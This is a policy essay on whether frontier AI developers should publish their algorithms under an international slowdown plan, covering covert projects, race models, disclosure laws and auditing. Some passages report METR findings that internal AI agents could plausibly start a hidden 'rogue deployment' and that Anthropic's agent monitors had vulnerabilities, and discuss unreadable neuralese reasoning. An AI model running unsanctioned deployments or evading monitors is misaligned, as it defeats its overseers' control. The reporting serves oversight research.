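A training environment is a task with a way to score the result, such as a broken program and the tests that a repair must pass. A company may need hundreds of thousands of them for reinforcement learning. The idea is easy to understand, but someone has to build each task and check that a model can't cheat on it. If a library of these environments filled a terabyte, copying it from the research site would use the public channel's full capacity for twelve days, and everyone could see who had requested it.

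Software written for specific hardware would suit a covert project especially badly. Diverted chips would come from whatever sales the state could disguise, so they might be of several makes and generations. Training code that a company has tuned for 100,000 identical chips in one building may run poorly on a mixed collection spread over a dozen sites.

If regulators steered companies towards less portable advances, and so lowered the leak fraction under full publication from 67 to 40 per cent, the project's five-year gain would fall from 40 to 9. That is less than the 13 it would get under filtered transparency without steering. However, regulators would have to predict which research will lead to a portable idea, and researchers often don't know that themselves.

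Some published methods would help a covert project more than anyone else, because everyone else would agree not to use them. Suppose the signatories ban the training method that cuts compute by two-thirds because it makes reasoning unreadable, which they consider too dangerous. A covert project could still use it and save compute that the declared developers could not. A commenter on Plan A asked what would stop a secret project from recreating banned algorithms. Little would, apart from detection. This is a good reason to withhold a banned method's working code, although the public would still need to know enough about the method to judge whether the ban was sensible.

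### Methods that pay off only at scale

The 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues is the main evidence that some algorithms are far more useful to developers with a lot of compute. They first ran ablations, changing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the inventions they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, but the actual combined gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped.

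They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, while most later refinements to the transformer gave about the same saving at every size tested.

The team extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated that the move from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88 per cent of the estimated progress on a logarithmic scale. For very small training runs, all the progress from 2012 to 2023 came to less than a factor of 100.

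Gundlach and colleagues conclude that companies with large computing budgets have gained much more from new algorithms than small developers have. A covert project would be a small developer by the standards of its time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the point with an extreme formula. The usual model gives capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The extreme formula is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T. Suppose the frontier has A = 200 and T = 200, and a covert project with T = 1 obtains all of the frontier's algorithms. The project would be 200-fold behind under the usual formula but 40,000-fold behind under the extreme one, because raising A beyond 1 wouldn't help it.

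The real effect is surely weaker than that. The transformer, the study's main example of a scale-dependent method, still helped at the smallest sizes. Its inventors also published it in a short paper that anyone could copy, so a method can spread easily even if its full value appears only with a lot of compute.

A project with 500,000 H100s would also be small only by comparison. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations in a 90-day training run. That is more than 100,000 times the 1.3 × 10^22 operations that Gundlach and colleagues use for their 2023 estimates, so the project could take full advantage of every scale-dependent method in their study. Its size would limit its gains only from future methods that need even more compute, and nobody knows how many of those there will be.

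The study has other limits. Its largest model had 29 million parameters, or weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, so the figure of 352 rests on a long extrapolation. The team could not rule out that LSTMs would scale better with better settings, and it tested neither new training data nor reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues had looked for this kind of scale dependence in the historical record and found that it contributed little. The controlled experiments seem to be better evidence than that record on the designs they compared, because time and compute rose together historically and are hard to separate, but they are weaker evidence about the frontier in 2026.

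*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the finding but adds another possible explanation. Perhaps developers found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up, and would have found different ones if chips had been scarce. If so, researchers using Plan A's growing data centres would keep developing algorithms of limited use to a covert project. A treaty that capped compute might lead the world's best researchers to look for algorithms that need less of it, which would be more useful to a covert project.

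This matters for a dispute among people broadly sympathetic to Plan A. Tom Davidson worries that large new data centres are "dry tinder", because governments could quickly use all those chips to race if the deal collapsed. One person who worked on the project would rather restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and thinks this alone might buy 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. The group could imagine such a version of the plan and sees some advantages, including easier enforcement. But a defender of the existing plan pointed out that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. With fewer declared chips and more progress in algorithms, the same hidden stock of chips would be a greater threat.

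One author made a similar point about shutting down AI research altogether and dismantling the chip industry. Under Plan A, a hidden project with 100,000 chips wouldn't gain much advantage, because everyone else would have better AI. After a ten-year shutdown, the same project might have improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold on its own and be the only serious project in the world. The author did not think either plan was obviously better.

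### A breakthrough that needs few chips

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts the assumption behind all these calculations, that a covert project needs a great many chips. In a comment from about a year before Plan A, he described the path to human-level AI as "bottlenecked by researchers playing with toy models", who publish what they find. He expected that once they found the right approach, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. A critic of Plan A quoted him to argue that rules about giant data centres might delay disaster without preventing it.

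A thousandfold algorithmic improvement that worked at small scale would undermine the plan, because a team with 10,000 chips would have the effective compute of 10 million, and inspectors could not find every group of 10,000 chips. Another commenter used the human brain to argue that such an improvement is possible. By a common estimate, the brain does about as much computing as a single H100, so 1.5 million H100s could run more than a million brain-like systems. The commenter imagined a project that ran one such system at 100 times human speed, giving it 25 years of experience in three months. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how to write the program, but the example shows that today's methods may be far from the limit.

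One of the plan's authors replied that sudden architectural improvements that work with much less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. The author added that people have long tried and failed to find brain-like designs, which suggests the problem is hard, and saw no reason why Plan A would put much more effort into the search. Another participant thought the worry was misplaced, saying that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which is close to the figure from Gundlach and colleagues.

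The historical record gives the reply some support. If small training runs became less than 100 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, the average gain was at most about a factor of 1.5 a year, and no single invention came near a thousandfold improvement. But this record covers one family of methods during a period when compute was becoming more plentiful, so it is weak evidence about an entirely different approach, which is what Byrnes has in mind. The author also conceded that advances in neuroscience might make a brain-like design easier to find. That concession is larger than it seems, because under Plan A, millions or billions of AI systems at the level of human geniuses would speed up science in the 2030s, presumably including neuroscience.

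Even a rare event becomes likely enough to matter if a plan has to last for ten years or more. A 1 per cent annual chance of a large low-compute breakthrough becomes about 10 per cent over ten years, and a 3 per cent annual chance becomes 26 per cent, but nobody has a good way to choose between these figures.

If the breakthrough did happen, the choice between total and filtered transparency might matter less than it seems. Filtering covers research inside guarded frontier sites, but Byrnes expects the discovery to come from people with small models, who could work at a university or at home. Stopping them from sharing it would require restrictions on ordinary academic publishing, such as the criminal penalties that one critic of Plan A proposed. Filtering would help only if the discovery happened at a frontier site. It could then help a great deal, since the AI Futures Project accepts that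 its own plan would immediately and irreversibly give a new paradigm to any covert projects.

Plan A tries to discourage the search for radically better algorithms by requiring any company that finds one to share it. This should reduce the number of people looking, but not to zero, and a covert project short of chips would have a strong reason to look. Ordinary progress also slowly reduces the hardware needed to train a dangerous system. Alexander gives this as a reason for the two countries to get what they want from the deal within a few decades, because once researchers can train such a system on a university laboratory's hardware, neither government can verify that nobody is doing so.

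## Would publication slow the race between developers or speed it up?

The AI Futures Project expects publication to slow the discovery of new algorithms, which would leave fewer for a covert project to obtain from leaks. In the group's view, companies all race to find better algorithms today because these are a leading company's main protection against its competitors. Under Plan A, companies would have to share every algorithm immediately, so they would have less reason to look for new ones. Regulators would also limit algorithmic progress directly.

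The transparency plan illustrates this with neuralese, internal reasoning that people cannot read. Many AI researchers would be sorry to see readable reasoning disappear, yet each company has a reason to work on neuralese because a rival might develop it first. Under total research transparency, a company would notice at once if a rival made a serious attempt, so it would not need its own programme as a precaution. It would also gain little by going first, since its model would become harder to monitor while every competitor received the method. Under filtered transparency, the company could hope to keep the method to itself, so it would have a reason to do the research and perhaps to persuade the government that neuralese was less dangerous than it sounded.

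Auditors could provide part of this benefit without publishing anything. If they credibly told every company that nobody was working on neuralese, each could drop the programme it runs as insurance against its rivals. But companies would still have a reason to find the method first unless it was shared.

### What the inventor keeps

Companies would still gain something from their research if they published all of it. Suppose a company spends $100 million to find a training method that cuts compute by two-thirds, and its next training run would otherwise cost $1 billion. The method saves the company about $667 million on that run, even if every rival copies it the same day.

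However, five companies that would each save $667 million might all wait for one of the others to spend the $100 million. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that published research becomes a public good, which people tend to invest too little in. Compulsory sharing might therefore cut research investment drastically. One of the plan's authors replied that this was "a feature, not a bug", because the plan is meant to make progress come mainly from more compute. The author expected some algorithmic progress to continue anyway, since alignment research probably can't succeed without producing some.

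Another commenter thought the plan exaggerated the disincentive because it ignored first-mover advantage. The inventor has working code on its own machines while competitors are still adapting theirs. If that takes them two months, the inventor can release a better product in the meantime and sign up customers who may not bother to switch back.

### Credit and shared results

Publication might even make algorithms improve faster. Nevin Freeman, who runs the company Reserve, made this argument to two of Plan A's authors on the company's podcast, *Buying Into the Singularity*. He argued that AI companies would still earn plenty of money if they had to publish, and that gifted researchers, who already enjoy solving problems, would enjoy it more if everyone knew who had solved them. He thought DeepMind and OpenAI had published so much in their early days because they needed to in order to attract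 the people they wanted. In his view, compulsory publication would recreate academic life inside extremely well-funded companies.

Researchers also work faster when they can build on each other's results. The LessWrong critic who wants to limit advanced methods to people with a security clearance expects a ban on sharing to slow the field drastically, because the transformer and the discoveries behind it came from researchers who shared their ideas freely.

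These effects counteract the weaker incentive to invest. If sharing made each researcher 50 per cent more productive, progress would slow only if companies cut their research effort by more than a third. There seem to be no good estimates of either the gain in productivity or the fall in investment. The history of AI doesn't settle the question, because commercial stakes were much smaller in the years of open publication. Progress has stayed fast since the leading laboratories became more secretive, so fast progress doesn't require openness.

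Romeo Dean, one of the two authors on the podcast, found Freeman's argument plausible. He conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithms "does in fact need to come from the regulatory side". He also expected such regulation to be extremely hard. Officials would have to weigh the safety of each step and the threat from secret projects against the yearly risk that the deal collapses.

A commenter on Plan A doubted that governments could manage it. The commenter thought agencies would be slow and overloaded and could at most halve the pace of algorithmic progress, while companies and countries more willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage. Dean's own rough guess was that algorithms now become about ten times as efficient each year. Five years at that rate would bring a 100,000-fold gain, and half the pace would still bring about a 300-fold gain. The commenter therefore preferred that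 governments control chips and the machines that make them, because inspectors can count them.

### How knowledge of rivals can make a race more dangerous

Publication may also affect how careful developers are. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The teams' enmity, e, measures how much they mind losing. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for them as a disaster.

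Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. The trailing team can win only if it chooses a safety level below s − Δ. It will do so if that is worth more to it than the leader's victory, which it values at (1 − e) × s. To stay ahead, the leader can afford a safety level of at most

s = Δ / e

or full safety if the result is above 1. With full enmity and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

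In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, ignorance is safer on average, a finding the abstract describes as surprising. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is total. If two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If they know both, the average gap between them is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. The risk rises because teams that can see the race is close know they have to cut corners to win, whereas a team that doesn't know its position would be giving up safety for an uncertain gain. Extra teams also increase the danger, and with four ignorant teams instead of two, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent.

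This result is about knowing how far a rival has got, which a team could learn without seeing the rival's methods. Sharing the methods would shrink the gap between teams. If the gap fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 80 per cent. But sharing might also reduce enmity, since losing would be less painful if the loser received the winner's algorithms. If enmity halved as well, the chance would return to 60 per cent. In this model, publication makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap.

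The model leaves out much of what Plan A relies on. The teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other, and there is no regulator to stop a careless one. Their capabilities are also fixed from the start, so the model can't show whether companies would do less research if they had to share it.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues informally, without equations, that sharing technical information could intensify a race, but that openness also makes it less likely that one group will monopolise the technology. The worry about racing also depends on the size of the lead. A developer can spend a year on safety and still win if it leads by two years, but not if it leads by two months. A shrinking lead is most worrying where only a lead gives developers time for safety work. If a treaty forces every developer to wait, a small lead does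 less harm.

### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms in this position. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the more advanced firm goes further, and a firm that stops can't start again. Both firms stop by a definite point if each sees immediately when the other stops, but they may both race until disaster strikes if the news travels slowly enough. Fudenberg and Koh note that such questions can't arise in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because nobody in it has time to observe and respond.

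But faster monitoring doesn't always help. When the firms only moderately trust each other to act rationally, faster monitoring can tempt each firm to keep going until it has seen the other stop. An early stop becomes stable again only when monitoring is faster still.

In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms speed up and slow down as they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible whenever the best AI gets ahead of it. The firms can race, or they can keep pace with safety and each threaten to race if the other cheats. If a firm's progress becomes visible only after a lag of L, a cheat can build up a hidden lead of

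L × (1 − g)

If the lag is six months and safety research runs at half the firms' top speed, the hidden lead equals three months of full-speed work.

When the risk is low compared with the profits, the firms won't hold back, however visible their work is. When the risk is high, they can keep their progress in step with safety even if the lag is long. In between, they keep holding back only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR's, could shorten the lag.

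Both models support telling rivals how far a company has progressed, but neither requires the company to reveal its methods. Publishing a record like OpenAI's pretraining loss, or an evaluator's report on unreleased models, might be enough.

The second model also gives a rough idea of what sharing methods would add. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. The paper's examples set α at 2 and β at 1, so a firm that advances alone gains at a rate of 2. If its rival could copy every advance immediately, the firm would gain at a rate of only 1, so publication would halve the reward for racing.

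There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people choosing between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. Sharing methods might therefore make laggards more careful by keeping them close to the leader. Publicly showing who is ahead without sharing methods could have the opposite effect. But people in a simple game may not behave like companies with boards, regulators and billions of dollars at stake.

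### What the United States would give up

Secrecy may make other states race harder. The LessWrong critic compared restrictions on AI research with the US government's long-standing limits on publishing military radar technology. But the critic conceded that keeping American AI research from foreign powers would encourage them to invest more in their own, and thought avoiding this was worth a lot. This is partly why the critic proposed stationing Chinese researchers in American laboratories. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that a country which races makes its opponents more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing probably promotes secrecy. If both effects are real, secrecy and racing reinforce each other. The size of these effects is hard to judge, because China would have strong reasons to invest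 in AI even if American companies published everything.

Publication would reduce the United States' lead but not eliminate it. On the podcast, Dean said that large American technology companies invest four or five times as much capital as their Chinese counterparts. If American companies had five times as many chips as Chinese ones and algorithms twice as efficient, they would have ten times the effective compute, and publishing the algorithms would reduce that to five times. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the METR researcher who would welcome full publication nevertheless described the loss as "a huge chunk" of America's geopolitical lead. The researcher added that Plan A would probably shrink the lead in compute too, since it also regulates chips.

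In return, the United States might get China's agreement to slow down. One commenter argued that China's leaders have a reason to negotiate because they have too little compute and are on course to lose the race. Access to American research would give them another reason. But the United States could not take its algorithms back if the deal collapsed. A reader of Plan A worried that by then dozens of companies might build superintelligence, rather than one or two. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* had already counted 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger rises with more teams and with smaller gaps between them. To limit this danger, Plan A would have each side destroy its own data centres if the deal ends, before the other can seize them, so that much of the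 world's AI compute disappears.

### Who gains power and who would object

The table gives a rough guess at how different groups would fare if all frontier developers had to publish their algorithms.

| Group | Main effect | Likely attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the best algorithms | Lose much of their advantage | Mostly against |
| Companies with many chips but weaker algorithms | Catch up quickly | Mostly in favour |
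| Universities and small developers | Can study the newest methods but can't afford to use them at full scale | In favour |
| US government | Understands the technology better but loses part of its lead | Divided |
| Chinese government | Gets American methods but has to reveal its own | Uncertain |
| Other countries | Move closer to the frontier | Mostly in favour |

The AI Futures Project considers this redistribution a benefit. It expects power to depend increasingly on who controls the best AI systems, and it fears a global oligarchy if a few companies in one country own them all. If many companies in several countries offered similar systems, customers could leave a company that manipulated its models, and citizens could use a foreign AI to check their own government's claims.

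Publication can't achieve this alone, because it shares ideas but not chips. A company with ten times as many chips as its rival would still be far ahead if both used the same algorithms. The main winners might be the handful of companies that can afford enormous data centres. Still, compulsory publication would hurt the current leaders, unlike most other safety rules. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies and their profits, but that objection would be hard to make against compulsory publication.

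A rule requiring publication would also be hard to pass. The transparency plan itself predicts opposition from the leading companies and large parts of the US executive branch. In a post with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wants the American government to defend the country's advantage in compute and disrupt distillation by Chinese laboratories, which it describes as illicitly extracting American companies' innovations. A company with that view is unlikely to welcome a rule making it publish its innovations, though it might object less if a verified deal made Chinese companies publish theirs too.

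Support for slowing down is much broader. After Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to pace the frontier, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI soon backed the idea. More than 1,300 people signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the necessary tools. None of this commits anyone to publishing algorithms. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, companies could make a slowdown more stable by letting rivals or evaluators see how capable their unreleased models are, without revealing the methods they most want to protect.

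## What must companies disclose today, and what do outsiders learn from it?

California and the European Union already require frontier developers to disclose some information, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. The state laws require companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risks, but not to disclose their algorithms. European officials can also ask how a company trained a model, but they keep the answers confidential.

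### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, roughly what 31,000 H100s can do in 90 days. Most of its duties apply to developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, developers must also publish basic facts about it, summaries of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

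Companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days. The public can't obtain these summaries or reports through a records request, but from January 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals once a year.

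Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Martinez (2025) notes that the right to redact covers only published documents, and worries that trade secrets could be exposed, including those that developers license from other firms under confidentiality agreements. The risk to algorithmic secrets seems small, because officials receive summaries that the company writes, and SB 53 does not require companies to disclose training methods.

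Suppose a company adopts the training method that cuts compute by two-thirds but makes part of a model's reasoning unreadable, and uses the new model only for its own research for months. The public would learn nothing during that time, because the company doesn't have to publish a report until it offers the model to others. The Office of Emergency Services would get a summary of the risk assessment, if the company had made one. On release, the public might read that the company can no longer monitor the model's reasoning as well as before, if the assessment covered this, but nobody outside the company would learn the method.

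Secret algorithms can also put a model outside the law's scope. With the new method, a model that would normally need 2 × 10^26 operations needs only about 0.7 × 10^26, so it falls below the threshold despite being just as capable. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but SB 53 gives it no right to learn which methods have made the old threshold too high.

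Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so this provision would not oblige a company to tell anyone if a covert project stole a model and quietly used it for research. The law protects some employees who raise the alarm, but only if their job is to deal with the risk of such incidents and they go to the authorities or certain colleagues, not to the press. The fine for breaking the law is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

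### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same rules on what to publish, report confidentially and redact. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and repeat offenders can be fined $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may also consider further publication requirements. Without waiting for the legislature, it could therefore ask for some of the indicators of AI progress that Toner and colleagues recommend.

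The New York bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but lawmakers removed that provision. Illinois has since passed the first such requirement in the United States. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and the yearly audits become compulsory only in January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

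The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all such developers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few with the most advanced models.

The EU's AI Act requires each developer to keep technical documentation that describes the model's architecture, training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU's AI Office can request this documentation, and companies that build products on the model are entitled to the parts they need within 14 days. The code recommends publishing the documentation but doesn't require it, though the public does get a summary of the training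 content.

Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), developers send the AI Office a report on each model's risks. They publish a shortened version if this is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and may leave out of it sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

| Law | What everyone can read | What only officials receive | Status in December 2026 |
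|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Risk framework; summaries of risk assessments at release | Summaries of risks from internal use; incidents within 15 days | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | Much the same as New York | From January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
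| EU AI Act and code | Summary of training content; shortened safety reports where necessary | Design and training methods on request; fuller safety reports | In force |

None of the four laws requires companies to tell the public how fast their research is advancing, and incident reports mostly stay with officials. Neither kind of information would usually help a covert project much, so the laws leave the public without some information that companies could publish at little risk.

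One reason may be that legislators modeled the rules on what companies already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state, European and voluntary rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. SB 53 states that the major developers had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them consistently.

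### Will Congress override the states?

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Such an order can lead to lawsuits, but it doesn't repeal state laws.

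Congress could override state laws, and in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would do so for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Trump had signed another order a few days earlier that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to the same article.

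The draft's rules for frontier models closely track those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Replacing the state laws with the draft might therefore change fairly little about what companies publish. Ending the states' experimentation could be the greater loss. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrows its pre-emption of state laws.

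The dispute was still going on in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the previous December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

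### A falling score for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index roughly measures what companies disclose beyond these legal duties. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company out of 100 for what it discloses about its flagship model, in 15 areas that include training data, access to the model and monitoring after release. In the third edition, which Stanford HAI announced in December 2025, 13 companies averaged 40, down from an average of 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

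The 18-point drop overstates how much companies changed. The researchers revised their indicators for the first time and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. If those four averaged 20, the other nine averaged about 49, and half of the drop would come from the change in which companies were scored. Some of the decline is real. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for Llama 4. Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late.

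The information companies leave out matters more than their total score when choosing between publication and secrecy. The whole industry is opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models and how the models affect society. Disclosing use and social effects would give a covert project almost nothing. Training data is a harder case because a good dataset is valuable, but it could also contain material that gives a model a hidden loyalty. IBM was the only company to describe its data well enough for outsiders to reproduce it, and it also gave auditors and other outsiders access to the data. But IBM isn't racing at the frontier and probably has less to lose from disclosure.

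### METR's access to four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report tested how much a few auditors can learn when companies voluntarily give them access. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR could use the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received private information, such as how the companies used these models themselves. METR studied what the models could do, how well aligned they were and how closely the companies monitored them. It concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

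This conclusion is useful to a regulator and contains nothing a covert project could copy. METR reached it after seeing several competitors from the inside, which no single company can do. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of how plausible such a deployment was, because much of the evidence is private.

The evidence came partly from a questionnaire. According to Planned Obsolescence, the METR researcher's blog, lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them, and companies could redact whatever they chose. All four said their models did not use architectures that allow reasoning in neuralese. This is useful, but a company that had used the training method from the example might truthfully have said the same, because the method changes how the model learns to reason and need not change its architecture. To find out whether a company had used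 it, an auditor would have had to ask openly about training, which METR could not do.

The researcher also says that many companies intend not to put "too much training pressure" on a model's written reasoning, but that several have reported doing so by accident. A questionnaire about policy won't reveal such accidents unless the company has already found them.

An embedded auditor can discover things that the company doesn't know and so couldn't disclose in a questionnaire. In March 2026 METR reported that a member of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise covered only part of the monitoring at one company, so it is little evidence of how secure other companies are.

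In February 2026 Anthropic published a report with a section on the risk of its models automating AI research. METR also reviewed that section, with access to five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to mark each conclusion that depends on private evidence, so that readers can tell which judgements they can check and which they have to take on trust. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines discussed in the review, which would let outsiders benefit a little from the evidence METR had seen.

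### Auditors whom the company picks

When access is voluntary, a company can refuse it. METR's report covered four companies, but not xAI or DeepSeek. A legal duty like the one in Illinois solves this problem but creates others.

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules stop the developer from paying for a favorable report, but an auditor who is too critical may still not be hired again the next year. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in a version from before final passage, lets the developer forbid auditors to take notes or copy documents, require them to work on its premises, and bind them to confidentiality. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials also receive the redacted copy.

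The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

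AI is harder to audit than smoke emissions, which anyone with the right equipment can measure. Experts disagree about how to measure a model's honesty, and few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer. But the practice of assigning auditors would be fairly easy to copy. New York and Illinois are already set to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws, and a similar charge could pay for auditors the state selects. The auditors would then depend less on the companies but more on the state, which is a drawback if people are worried about the state.

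The law limits what even a well-chosen auditor can check. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which mainly means following its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. The framework is public, so outsiders could criticise it, but they wouldn't know enough about the newest methods to say what it should cover. Scientists at rival companies might, but a company is unlikely to accept them as auditors.

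### Proving compliance without showing the method

Cryptography might let a company prove that it has followed a rule while showing auditors very little. A simple version combines digital fingerprints with spot checks:

1. The company divides the log of a training run into a million segments. As each one is finished, it computes the segment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the segment, and gives it to the auditor. Nobody can work back from the hash to the contents.
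2. After the run, the auditor picks 3,000 segments at random, and the company has to show them.
3. The auditor checks that they match their hashes and that none breaks the rule.

If one segment in a thousand breaks the rule, an auditor who reads 3,000 segments, or 0.3 per cent of the log, has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.999^3000). The company can't rewrite the bad segments once it knows which ones the auditor wants, because they would no longer match.

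A zero-knowledge proof could go further by letting the auditor verify what answer a program gave when run on the hidden log, without seeing any of the log. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the program itself, so for now it suits small checks better than an entire frontier training run. Alternatively, the auditor's program could run on secure hardware at the company and send out only a yes or no.

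These techniques can all prove that a log hasn't changed, but not that it was accurate or complete when the company made it. A company could train on chips it never logged, so the auditor also needs an independent count of the chips and their running time. This is one reason verifying compute is such a large part of Plan A.

The answers can leak secrets. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but twenty can single out one design among a million (2^20 ≈ 1.05 million). An auditor who secretly worked for a covert project could learn a lot from well-chosen questions. Someone therefore has to approve the questions in advance, which brings back some of the rigidity METR complained about.

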